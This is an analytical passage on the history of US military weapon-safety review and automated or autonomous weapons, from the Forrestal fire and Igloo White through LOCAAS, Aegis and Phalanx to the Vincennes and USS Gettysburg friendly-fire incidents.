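On 29 July 1967, aircraft on the carrier USS *Forrestal* were preparing to attack North Vietnam when a Zuni rocket fired by accident and hit other aircraft on the deck. The fire killed 134 sailors, injured 161 and caused $72 million in damage, according to Kratovil's *Department of the Navy Risk Management Program for the Safe Manufacture, Storage* (1998). Investigators traced the launch to a surge of electricity as a pilot switched to the aircraft's own power. The surge should not have reached the rocket, but crews had been saving time by connecting the firing circuits before aircraft reached the catapult. They relied on a safety pin to prevent a launch, and this rocket's pin evidently failed. As in the missile silos, the accident came from several conditions that might have been harmless separately.

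Before the fire, the manufacturer and the official buying a weapon were mainly responsible for the safety of its design, and they made few formal safety studies. The investigators recommended an independent board, and in 1968 the Navy created the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board. The board first met on 22 May to examine the device that detonates the Mk 48 torpedo. At first, it could do little about weapons already in service. In January 1969, the exhaust from an aircraft starting unit heated a Zuni rocket on USS *Enterprise* until its warhead exploded, and the resulting fire killed 28 people.

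The board's interests gradually widened from explosives and fuzes to include fire-control systems and software. By 1998 it was holding about 55 formal reviews a year. Members can have no responsibility for designing, producing or using the weapon under review, but they depend on its program office for all their data. The office has two hours to present its case, including questions. Ideally, the board examines a weapon four times, starting early in development, when changes are cheaper.

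The board can withhold its approval, but it cannot veto a weapon. According to the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity's *Weapons Systems and Explosives Safety in a Joint Warfighting Environment* (2005), it either concurs or does not concur with a design and recommends changes. Navy rules required an appropriate review before a weapon could enter shipboard or aircraft testing, or production. But Kratovil writes that the board had no authority to impede a weapon's normal progress, and acquisition officials make the final decision on risk. An objection can still be powerful, because an official who overrules it must sign for the risk and may have to explain that decision after an accident.

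Programs can also test a weapon before the board has finished reviewing it. The U.S. Marine Corps describes a test in which a SkyRaider drone dropped a live munition, Mjölnir, that had not completed the board's full process. Naval aviation authorities reviewed the drone, the test range plan and the safety measures, then issued a temporary flight clearance. That seems reasonable for a controlled test, as long as nobody treats the clearance as permission to issue the munition to units.

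### Joint reviews and the limits of the boards

The Army and the Air Force have their own boards. The Air Force's Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board approves live flight tests and certifies munitions for operational use. Separate boards became a problem as the services began operating together, because a weapon that is safe on an Army base may not be safe on a ship. When the carrier *Dwight D. Eisenhower* took on Army helicopters in 1994, the Navy barred their crews from bringing thermite grenades aboard because there were too many to fit in the lockers from which sailors could dump burning munitions overboard. In 2001 the carrier *Kitty Hawk* carried Army special operations forces whose munitions might react to radio and radar energy. The ship had to restrict its transmissions while crews handled the munitions, which limited its ability to communicate and to detect and track other craft.

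The Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014) requires the services' review boards to jointly review any weapon that two or more services will use. The weapon's program normally sends the boards its safety data at least 45 days before a meeting. Specialist panels may examine the fuze and the software separately. The boards then issue one set of findings, which must record any disagreement between them. The review must take place before units receive the weapon for operational use.

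If the boards and the program cannot resolve a finding, each chair explains the risk and any limits on the weapon's use. The program manager takes the dispute to the acquisition officials, who may accept the risk and record restrictions on using, storing or transporting the weapon. The program also pays for the reviewers' labor and travel where necessary. This is another way the reviewers depend on the program they are judging, though it does not make them dishonest.

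Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, argues that this kind of review can also provide safety assurance for autonomous weapons, with minor changes as the technology develops. He was an autonomy analyst on the US military's Joint Staff. His argument is strongest for hazards that autonomous weapons share with other weapons, such as a fuze that arms too early or a command that fires the wrong launcher. It is weaker for mistaken attacks because, as Hall writes, operators find it increasingly difficult to predict how a system will behave against an enemy who adapts.

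The Navy's board leaves the program office to show that a weapon performs as required. Safety reviewers can ask what would happen if a gun misidentified a helicopter and whether the safeguards would stop the gun. They do not establish how well the gun recognizes targets during enemy jamming, and they cannot approve each place where a commander may later switch it on. Lawyers review the weapon's legality separately, and autonomous weapons may also need a senior policy review.

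Safety boards can also protect people only if programs submit weapons to them and follow the rules they enforce. The Daily Beast's *Secret Memo Calls Out Pentagon Pete for Drone ‘Mishaps’* reports that a small drone exploded during troubleshooting involving Army Special Forces soldiers. Afterward, an Army explosives safety specialist warned in a memo that the Pentagon's rush to field cheap armed drones was leading people to ignore "basic explosive safety principles".

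## Weapons that search for their own targets, and those the military gave up

A safety board could judge whether a missile might explode on a ship's deck, but it could not predict what the missile would come across while searching for a target. To control that danger, the military mainly limited what a weapon could attack, how large an area it could search and how long it could search. An early attempt to find targets by machine, over Laos in the late 1960s, had much weaker limits.

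### Igloo White

From late 1967 the Air Force used Igloo White to find North Vietnamese trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads through Laos. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes some 20,000 battery-powered sensors, most dropped from aircraft. Some hung in the trees and picked up sound, while others stuck in the ground and picked up vibration. Circling aircraft relayed the signals to a center in Thailand, where computers matched each signal to a sensor's location. Analysts could follow a convoy from one sensor to the next and predict where it would be when the bombers arrived, sometimes within five minutes.

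The sensors could not show who was driving. Wind, thunder and animals, especially frogs, also set off the vibration sensors, and the North Vietnamese drove animals up the trail to cause false alarms. The project's planners had briefly considered training pigeons to carry explosives onto trucks, but pigeons, like the vibration sensors, could not tell a communist truck from any other. Crews in the relay aircraft could listen to engines and voices through the microphones, which helped, but they could not tell from a voice whether the speaker was a soldier or a villager.

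The choice of bombs made these errors more dangerous. Brigadier General William Evans explained in 1971 that "we never actually 'see' the trucks as point targets", so aircraft used weapons that covered the whole zone where analysts thought the trucks were. According to The Nation's *Automated Warfare Is Nothing New*, the military sometimes bombed an entire area because a single sensor might have gone off. An airborne command center controlled the strikes, as it did others in Laos, so the article seems to overstate the role of computers when it claims they decided where and when to drop the bombs. Machines did the detecting and much of the tracking, and people ordered the attacks, often on evidence that could not identify the victims.

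It was also hard to learn from mistakes. The Air Force reported destroying or damaging 20,000 trucks in the dry season of 1970–71, more than the US embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. American intelligence agencies discounted the pilots' claims by 75 percent, although an Air Force historian later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported. Officials who could not agree on how many trucks had been hit had little chance of knowing how many civilians the bombs had killed.

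### Limits on target, area and time

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) calls the harm a failing weapon could do before a person could correct it its "damage potential". This depends on the weapon's targets, explosive power and range, and on how long it can keep failing. Four later American weapons limited these factors in different combinations. Areas at sea are in square nautical miles; a nautical mile is about 1.15 ordinary miles.

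| Weapon | Targets | Area at risk | Time | Means of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTOR mine | Submarines | About 50 square nautical miles | As long as the mine stayed active | No human control after activation |
| Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile | Ships | About 700 square nautical miles after a 30-minute flight | The flight, plus a search | None after launch |
| CBU-105 bomb | Armored vehicles | About 17 acres | A few seconds of searching | None once its munitions are searching |
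| LOCAAS | Missile launchers and armored vehicles | About 25 to 50 square nautical miles | 30 minutes, including the flight to the area | None at first; engineers later added a radio link |

CAPTOR was strictly limited in what it could attack and where, but only loosely in how long it could stay active. Its published range was 8,000 yards, so one mine could threaten submarines across about 50 square nautical miles, whereas a vessel has to pass over an ordinary mine to set it off. *Army of None*, Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, notes that mines can stay active for years, sometimes long after a war, unless they are built to shut themselves off. A minefield that was safe for friendly submarines when the Navy laid it could therefore become dangerous if a captain had an outdated chart or if the war ended. Even so, CAPTOR's designers accepted a high degree of autonomy because there were so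 few bystanders in deep water.

The CBU-105 had to find its targets almost immediately. Its canister releases ten submunitions, which descend by parachute. At a set height, each one fires small rockets that make it climb and spin, then flings out four puck-shaped disks called skeets. Each skeet searches the ground with laser and infrared sensors. If it detects a vehicle, it fires a metal slug into the roof, where the armor is thinnest.

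According to Work, one bomb covers an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet. The crew must already know a group of vehicles is there, because the skeets have only a few seconds to find them. Few other vehicles could drive into the area in that time. The remaining danger is that the crew has misidentified the group, or that a civilian vehicle is traveling in it. The short search is only weak evidence of deliberate restraint, because a disk thrown into the air cannot stay up for long.

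### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which entered service in 1982, could attack ships about 250 nautical miles away, far beyond the range of the firing ship's own sensors. *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), an article on the naval history site Naval Gazing, describes how the Navy tried to locate targets at that distance by combining reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction finders into a picture of ocean traffic, then estimating how far each ship had moved since the last report. By the time the missile was in service, this information usually reached the firing ship in less than an hour.

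An hour is a long time when the target is moving. The missile flew at about three-quarters of the speed of sound, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, so it needed about 30 minutes to travel 250 nautical miles. Suppose the crew knew exactly where an enemy ship was at launch. At 30 knots, or 30 nautical miles per hour, the ship could travel 15 nautical miles in any direction before the missile arrived. It could therefore be anywhere in a circle with an area of

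π × 15² ≈ 707 square nautical miles.

Any other ship in that circle was at risk. If the report was already an hour old at launch, the target had 90 minutes to move, and the radius grew to 45 nautical miles. Tripling the time made the area nine times larger, about 6,400 square nautical miles. If there was one merchant ship for every 200 square nautical miles, the smaller circle would contain three or four and the larger one about 32. Knowing the target's course would reduce the area to search, provided the ship did not turn.

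Planners chose flight paths that were likely to bring the missile within sight of its target but not of merchant ships. The missile also had a receiver to detect the radar signals of the intended type of ship. The receiver could protect a merchant ship, but it worked only if the target had its radar on. *Army of None*, which draws on an interview with Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the missile in the 1980s, concludes that the missile could not accurately distinguish enemy ships from merchant ships.

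Naval Gazing reports on a simulation from the 1980s. Of 139 missiles fired, 17 hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships, 8 hit neutral ships, and the other 61 apparently hit nothing. About one in ten hits was on a neutral ship. The Navy had wanted 90 percent of the missiles to hit the intended target, but only 12 percent did. These figures are only a rough guide to the danger at sea, because the number of neutral ships hit depends on how much ship traffic the simulation included, which Naval Gazing does not give.

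The Navy put the missile into service in 1982 even though it already knew about the identification problem. *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs*, a February 1981 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, described the fleet's identification of distant ships as "especially weak". The auditors also found that the Navy had never officially approved a need for the missile and that the threat it was meant to counter was relatively low. Each missile would cost about $4.4 million, five times as much as the shorter-range Harpoon.

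Commanders may have been more cautious than the officials who bought the missile. McGrath called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, the risk to merchant ships might have been acceptable, but in a lesser conflict a captain was unlikely to get permission to fire. McGrath also worried about wasting an expensive missile on empty sea when he might have to fight again the next day.

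The Navy retired the missile in 1994, after the Soviet threat disappeared, and converted its stock to attack targets on land. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes the missile's short life to the difficulty of identifying and targeting ships hundreds of miles away. That difficulty made the missile ineffective as well as dangerous, so its retirement is poor evidence that the Navy gave up a useful weapon for safety. The reluctance to fire it is better evidence of restraint, although the account comes from one officer's recollection and the reluctance was never tested in war.

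McGrath said he would most want a data link in a future missile. In January 2015, the destroyer USS *Kidd* fired a newer Tomahawk at a moving ship, according to C4ISRNET's *Networking enables Tomahawk to hit moving target* (2015). A surveillance aircraft reported the ship's position to a control center in California, which sent updates to the missile in flight, and the missile hit the ship. If the last update arrives two minutes before the missile does, a 30-knot ship can move only one nautical mile in that time, and the area to search shrinks from 707 square nautical miles to about three. But an enemy may be able to jam the link, leaving the missile to rely on older information. The Navy began planning an anti-ship version of this Tomahawk in 2017, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office.

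### LOCAAS

LOCAAS searched a much smaller area than the anti-ship Tomahawk, but it was meant to search over land, where there are usually many more bystanders. Its seeker swept a laser beam across the ground and measured the reflections to build a three-dimensional image, which software compared with the shapes of approved targets. Kosan (2001), in *United States Air Force Precision Engagement against Mobile Targets*, calls this the most promising sensor for finding such targets. In an Air Force project, a radar seeker had been unable to distinguish a missile launcher from a school bus.

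Fuel limited how long LOCAAS could search. It flew at about 200 knots for 30 minutes (Parsch, 2006, *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS*), so it could travel about 100 nautical miles. If an aircraft released it 50 nautical miles from the search area, it had about 15 minutes left to look for a target. The fuel limit kept LOCAAS from becoming a lasting hazard like a mine, but in 15 minutes a bus could still drive into an area that was empty when the crew last checked.

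Kosan reports that in tests the seeker detected targets 99 percent of the time and classified them correctly 95 percent of the time. These figures do not show how often the software would mistake a civilian vehicle for a target. Suppose the search area contains one missile launcher and 500 civilian vehicles, and the software wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in every 100. It would find five false targets for every real one. Kosan writes that the program was meeting its goals, which included a limit on attacks on false targets, but does not give the rate of such attacks. Engineers had specified the target shapes in advance, so the tests do not show whether such limits work with trained recognition software.

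Kosan, an Air Force major, believed that a person should choose the target wherever civilians were at risk. LOCAAS could not tell soldiers from civilians, while a person watching video from a weapon had a chance of noticing civilians. Kosan criticized the Air Force for concentrating on weapons that guided themselves while losing interest in those that crews steered by video. A better video-guided weapon would have cost about $200,000, while the target price for LOCAAS was $30,000. That low price also weakened McGrath's objection about wasting ammunition, which may be why the Air Force could consider sending several LOCAAS weapons to search at once.

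Work, who attributes the rejection of LOCAAS to fear of unintended engagements, adds that a data link could have solved the problem but would have raised the cost and created new vulnerabilities. Sources from the period show that concern about its targeting was real, but that the program had other problems too:

- **Immature technology:** In May 1997 officials rejected a proposed demonstration, partly because they doubted that the seeker and recognition software were ready. The Army also refused to help pay, according to FAS's *Powered LOCAAS ACTD*, an Air Force briefing slide. Support then recovered, and the Air Force's combat command ranked LOCAAS first among its weapons technology demonstrations, as FAS's *Powered LOCAAS ATD* shows.
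- **Money and competing projects:** Around 2000, Flight International reported a funding shortfall and an Air Force review that would also decide the future of Boeing's Small Smart Bomb. Kosan writes that early results favored a small bomb for fixed targets, which could use existing technology, while a weapon for moving targets needed more research. The decision on full development of LOCAAS slipped to 2005.
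- **Doubts about autonomous targeting:** LOCAAS passed its first complete test, including an autonomous search and attack, in March 2003. But the Air Force's questions about accuracy and reliability led planners to add a data link and a human decision, according to Flight International's *LOCAAS seeks to add man-in-loop*.

In 2005 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a successful test with an operator in the loop. The weapon flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes, searched an area and reported the targets it found. A year later, Parsch wrote that the Air Force had still not decided whether to buy it.

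Of these cases, LOCAAS best supports Work's view that the military will restrain itself. Officials questioned the weapon's targeting before it could hurt anyone, even though it had performed well in tests. But they first responded by adding an operator, which should have removed much of the danger, and the Air Force never fielded that version either, so fear of unintended engagements does not fully explain the decision not to field the weapon. Cost, vulnerability to jamming and competition from simpler bombs probably also mattered, though the surviving accounts do not show how much weight officials gave each.

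## Automatic fire under human supervision at sea with Aegis and Phalanx

When the Air Force was deciding whether LOCAAS could choose its own targets, the Navy had already spent two decades operating weapons that can fire without an order. These were the Phalanx gun and Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles and first went to sea on a cruiser in 1983. Both defend a ship against incoming threats, and in their automatic modes they are operator-supervised weapons.

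The Navy accepted automatic fire because a low-flying missile gives so little warning. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship cannot detect a missile below the horizon. If the radar is 50 feet above the water and the missile flies at 15 feet, the missile comes into view about 15 miles away. It reaches the ship in about 80 seconds at just under the speed of sound, or about 25 seconds at three times the speed of sound. In that time, the crew must identify the missile and launch an interceptor early enough to meet it at a safe distance.

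### How a crew sets the degree of automation

An Aegis crew can choose how much of this work to give the computer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the main settings, which the Navy calls doctrines, as follows.

| Setting | What the computer does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Displays the tracks and the data on each | Labels each track as friendly, unknown or hostile, and decides whether to fire |
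| IFF doctrine | Sends an IFF query to aircraft in a chosen area | Uses the replies to label tracks |
| Identification doctrine | Labels tracks by location, speed, course and IFF reply | Checks the labels and decides whether to fire |
| Drop-Track doctrine | Removes tracks that match preset criteria for false ones, such as echoes from bad weather | Works from the tracks that remain |
| Auto SM | Picks out threatening tracks and alerts the crew | Orders each missile launch |
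| Auto-Special | Fires at tracks that meet preset criteria | Can stop an engagement |

The crew can switch on the three middle doctrines (for IFF, identification and dropping tracks) separately or together. None of them fires weapons, but they affect what the captain sees before deciding to fire.

Each doctrine consists of if-then rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery 2019), a Naval War College paper by a serving Navy commander, lists what the rules can test, including a track's range, bearing, altitude, speed, course and IFF reply. A hypothetical rule might label a track hostile if it is within 20 miles, below 2,000 feet, faster than 250 knots and heading toward the ship, and has not given a friendly reply. Many anti-ship missiles would meet these conditions, but so would a Navy jet returning to a nearby carrier if its IFF reply did not get through.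 Raising the minimum speed would exclude some returning jets, but also slower missiles and drones.

The ship's Aegis operators write these statements. Before a deployment, they get information on the threats they are likely to meet in the region, and they should update the statements when the ship moves to another region. The captain is responsible for which settings the crew uses. In Auto-Special, much of the decision to fire is therefore made when an operator writes a statement and the captain allows its use, perhaps long before a particular aircraft appears.

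In practice the Navy rarely gives the computer that much autonomy. Montgomery writes that surface crews deliberately keep a person between identification and firing, using the doctrine statements and the Fire Inhibit Switch, a keyed switch that can disable the missile launchers. This makes Aegis semi-autonomous in ordinary use. Operators gave her two reasons. First, they regard the decision to kill as the captain's, even though a captain can delegate some duties to a tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the combat information center. Second, they do not trust Aegis enough. Many do not fully understand how the doctrine statements interact, and they know that coastlines and turbulent air can make the radar show false contacts or miss real ones.

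Montgomery considers this caution increasingly dangerous. In her fictional opening scenario, a salvo of supersonic missiles sinks a destroyer in the South China Sea because its crew has locked the launchers for a peacetime mission. The figures above suggest she is right about how little time crews have. But she wants crews to trust the machine more, and the operators' doubts seem reasonable as long as they cannot predict what a combination of rules will do.

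The Navy relies heavily on training to make human control work. Sailors qualify for each watch station by showing supervisors that they know the equipment and can do the job. The crew then drills as a team, first on its own ship and later with other ships, and the fleet commander certifies the ship before it deploys. A senior Navy official told reporters that commanders do not certify ships unless they are "manned, trained and equipped" for the mission, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025).

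In an air engagement, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the computer does too. Kahn and colleagues call this a bias toward the human, in contrast to the Army's preference for operating the similar Patriot system automatically. More people give the ship more chances to catch an error, but they help little if everyone is looking at the same wrong label, or if a junior sailor notices a problem and does not speak up.

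### The Phalanx gun and its accidents

The Phalanx has fewer settings. Its crew can leave it in standby, let it search and track while an operator decides when to fire, or switch it to automatic. The gun checks whether an approaching object's speed and course could make it hit the ship, and in automatic mode it fires if so. It does not send an IFF query. An operator can press a control to hold fire.

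That control may come too late because, as Scharre notes, a supervisor must first realize that something is wrong and then work out what to do. The early Phalanx fired 3,000 rounds a minute, so an operator who took three seconds to react would have stopped the gun after about 150 rounds.

Three accidents tested the design:

- **USS *El Paso*, October 1989:** During an exercise off the US East Coast, this amphibious cargo ship's Phalanx hit a target drone. As the drone fell toward the sea, it still met the gun's criteria for a threat, so the gun fired again. Rounds struck the bridge of another ship, USS *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer.
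- **USS *Jarrett*, February 1991:** During the Gulf War, Iraq launched an anti-ship missile toward the battleship USS *Missouri*. The battleship released chaff, a cloud of thin strips that reflect radar and can draw a missile away. The frigate *Jarrett*, a few miles off, had its Phalanx in automatic mode. The gun apparently took the chaff for a target, and four of its rounds hit the *Missouri*. Nobody died. A British destroyer shot down the missile.
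- ***Yūgiri*, June 1996:** An American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for this Japanese destroyer during an exercise in the Pacific. The ship's American-made Phalanx shot down the A-6 instead, and both crew members ejected safely. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's reach.

The guns in these cases do not seem to have malfunctioned. The *El Paso*'s gun fired at a falling object that resembled an incoming one, and its rules did not account for the ship in the line of fire. Engineers can block a gun from firing in fixed directions to protect its own ship's masts and deck, but other vessels can be in any direction. The *Jarrett*'s gun reacted to another ship's defenses, which would be unlikely to happen in tests of one ship at a time. The Phalanx is effective only to about a mile, but its rounds fly farther, so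 the *Missouri* was still in danger.

People also contributed to both accidents. The planners of the 1989 exercise let the *Iwo Jima* come within reach of stray rounds. The Japanese officer gave the order too soon, although the mistake would have been harmless if the gun had been able to distinguish an aircraft from the target behind it.

The Phalanx remains in service, and the carrier *George Washington* test-fired one in June 2026 (U.S. Pacific Fleet, *USS George Washington conducts CIWS live-fire test in Philippine Sea*, 2026). When a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement came within about a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* in January 2024, the ship shot it down with its Phalanx.

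### USS *Stark*, whose defenses did not fire

Keeping automatic weapons switched off is also risky. On 17 May 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, the frigate USS *Stark* was patrolling the Persian Gulf when an Iraqi aircraft approached. The crew tracked and radioed the aircraft but did not treat it as an attacker, since Iraq was not hostile to the United States. The aircraft fired two Exocet missiles, apparently mistaking the frigate for a ship trading with Iran. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The first missile did not explode, but its burning fuel spread fire through the ship.

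*Stark* carried a Phalanx but not Aegis. The gun was in standby, and the crew had not readied the chaff launchers. The ship's warning equipment did not alert the crew to the missiles in flight, and a lookout spotted the first one only seconds before it struck. Navy investigators blamed the captain and the tactical action officer for failing to prepare the ship to defend itself.

Automatic mode might not have saved the ship, because the Phalanx stood near the stern and the superstructure probably blocked its view of missiles coming from ahead. But in standby the gun had no chance of stopping them. The crew's choice of standby is easier to understand given that aircraft from several countries flew over the Gulf every day, and an automatic gun could not have identified the friendly ones.

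After the attack, the Navy made it clearer to captains that they could fire at an aircraft showing hostile intent without waiting for it to shoot first. When the *Vincennes* arrived the next year, captains in the Gulf also knew that 37 people had died because another captain hesitated, and that this had ended his career.

### What Aegis displayed on USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes*, one of the first Aegis ships, was fighting Iranian gunboats in and around the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by airliners and military aircraft, and flew toward the ship. Sailors in the combat information center mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The decision to fire came four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar, according to *Machine Failing* by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Captain Will Rogers III ordered the launch of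 two missiles, which destroyed the airliner.

Aegis did not fire by itself. The Navy's inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's computer records with the sailors' accounts and found serious differences.

| Question | Data in the system | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Was the aircraft climbing or descending? | Climbing, like an airliner after takeoff | Descending toward the ship |
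| What IFF reply did it send? | A code that civilian aircraft use | A military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
| What was it? | Radar could not show the type | An F-14 |

Kahn and colleagues go further and write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Ding, summarizing the inquiry, says only that the system supplied accurate data showing the aircraft climbing. Ding's narrower account is more plausible because a civilian code was good evidence of an airliner, but a military aircraft could send one too, so somebody still had to interpret it. Investigators thought that an operator had left his equipment querying the area around the airfield, where it could have picked up the military code from a military aircraft on the ground.

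The inquiry and the congressional hearings that followed mainly blamed human error under stress. The ship was already in a gun battle, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and everyone remembered the *Stark*. Investigators described "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect a particular event unconsciously fit the evidence to it. A sailor who is sure a fighter is attacking may notice a number that suggests a dive and overlook the ones that do not.

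Ding argues that the causes went back much further, to how the Navy and its contractor, RCA, had developed Aegis. The screens gave an aircraft's altitude but did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. An operator had to remember or write down an earlier altitude and compare it with the latest one. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with earlier combat systems during the Vietnam War, recalls pressing for an altitude-change indicator in the mid-1970s. He says he ended up screaming at his boss about it, but he did not get it.

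Navy crews had little chance to correct problems with the displays during development. The project followed a waterfall model, in which a team finishes the requirements, then the design, then the software, and tests the result near the end. By Jaffe's account, RCA sent the Navy a requirements document, and the Navy's representatives came back for one meeting of a few hours. By the time sailors used the displays, changing them would have been slow and expensive.

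The tests were also easier than combat. Congress's auditors described the Aegis tests in a report published three weeks after the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. Some testing took place on land in New Jersey without live missiles. Threats in the tests came from a predictable area, and other aircraft left the range beforehand, so crews could guess when and where an attack would begin. These findings are especially useful because the auditors did their interviews before the accident, without hindsight.

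A software feature may explain the false report of a descent more directly. Aegis ships shared tracks with other vessels, as ships had since the Naval Tactical Data System of the 1960s. The *Vincennes* had labeled the airliner track 4474, but USS *Sides*, a frigate working with it, had entered the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis seems to have merged the two tracks under 4131. It then reassigned 4474 to a Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A sailor who asked about 4474 would have received accurate information about the descending Navy aircraft instead of the airliner. Ding takes this reconstruction from an analysis by a Navy captain, Kristen Ann Dotterway. Alternatively, an operator may have misread the shrinking distance to the airliner as its altitude.

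Either explanation supports Ding's argument. If the number changed, the system should have warned the people using the old one. If somebody misread range as altitude, an arrow pointing up might have exposed the mistake. Navy leaders did suggest in their review studying a way for the displays to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. But Ding found that the 153-page official report mentions Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

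His case is weaker for the rest of the accident. A better altitude display would not have removed the false military code or helped the sailor who checked a schedule of commercial flights and failed to find Flight 655, which had left late. David Carlson, captain of the *Sides*, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat, so the misidentification was not inevitable. Experience also mattered. Ding cites a *Newsweek* investigation in which a fellow officer said that one tactical officer disliked computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes.

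The two accounts are compatible, since stress made the crew likely to make mistakes and the interface made this one hard to catch. The Navy could not prevent stress in future battles, so improving the display was the more dependable remedy. Jaffe was recalling events long afterward, and nobody can know whether his indicator would have changed Rogers's mind, but it would have contradicted the crew's most alarming report.

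It was hard to give crews a safe rule for identifying contacts. In a 1991 training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote, the Navy warned sailors that their IFF equipment might not be working and told them to gather other evidence. If time ran out without the correct reply, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." That may be sensible for a ship under missile attack, but it also means that a fault in the ship's own equipment can lead the crew to treat a friendly aircraft as an enemy.

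### The Red Sea campaign and USS *Gettysburg*

In late 2023 the Houthis began attacking ships in and near the Red Sea, beginning the Navy's longest period of air defense combat since the Second World War. By December 2024 they had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times. Crews often had to act without knowing what a weapon was aimed at. For example, the destroyer *Mason* shot down a drone flying toward it, although officials were not sure that the ship was the target (Correll, 2023, *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time*).

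On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The first missile destroyed one jet, and the second missed the other. The Navy published its investigation a year later with many passages blacked out. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* together give a fairly full account of it.

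The *Gettysburg* was responsible for the carrier group's air defense, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had rejoined it in the Red Sea about three days earlier. It took no part in planning that day's strike on Yemen. The air wing's plan for defending against aircraft and missiles went out without full approval from the air defense commander, and it did not reach every unit.

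After the strike aircraft took off, the Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than the Americans expected. Commanders reassigned some of the jets to defend the ships, which so surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, that he raised his concern with his superiors. As the jets came back, some radio messages went unanswered. People on the *Gettysburg* believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The crew's systems listed two jets still in the air as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

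The ship had two main ways to recognize its own aircraft. One was IFF. The other was Link 16, a radio network over which aircraft and ships share their positions and identities. With both working, an aircraft missing from one should still have shown up as friendly on the other. That night neither was dependable:

- **IFF:** It had failed in several ways during the deployment. Sometimes it displayed old replies, sometimes it left out the replies of the newest coded mode, and sometimes it did not match a reply to the right track. The sailors on watch did not know that it was not working.
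- **Link 16:** It had worked poorly for weeks, and it went down for about three hours that evening, coming back a little over two hours before the shooting.
- **Radar:** The *Gettysburg* had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before firing. An E-2D radar plane overhead, which could have provided another view, was having radar trouble as well.

The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that the two identification systems worked, which is more specific than general automation bias. Reports of the failures had not gone up the chain of command properly. If the sailors had been told about the fault, they might have questioned a missing friendly reply. Without that warning, the missing reply looked like evidence about the aircraft rather than a result of the ship's fault.

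The missile launches came about a minute apart. The first jet's two crew members watched the missile rise, apparently toward a drone, and then turn toward them. They ejected before it hit. The second crew used afterburners and prepared to eject, but the missile burned out its motor and passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

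Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." A military lawyer with the strike group's staff had noticed friendly tracks where the supposed missile was. The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. According to The War Zone, the *Gettysburg* ignored or did not hear calls to stop. The people who knew about the mistake could not get the people controlling the missiles to act in time, so an off switch would not have solved this problem.

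The investigators blamed Hodges most. Breaking Defense reports that they called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and judged it wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that his team had not helped him regain his understanding of the situation. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. "Forceful backup" means speaking up, and persisting, when you think a superior is making a mistake. Some sailors had been on watch for more than nine hours, according to WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025).

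More senior commanders had sent the ship into combat in this condition. One strike group official said he would have liked the ships to have more than two days of sailing together, so that crews could find out what did not work and try something else instead of going down a list of tasks. The *Gettysburg* was also the first ship to emerge from a long and troubled modernization program, according to American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025). Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the risk that had built up from poor equipment and limited proficiency. His admission is a serious criticism of certification, which is supposed to establish that a group is ready before it deploys.

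The Navy relieved Hodges about a month after the accident. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and begun 15 training initiatives. Officials said the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, so replacing one captain could not have fixed it. They said the repairs were still under way. They also withheld details of discipline, which makes it hard to judge whether the Navy held senior commanders or contractors to the same standard as the captain.

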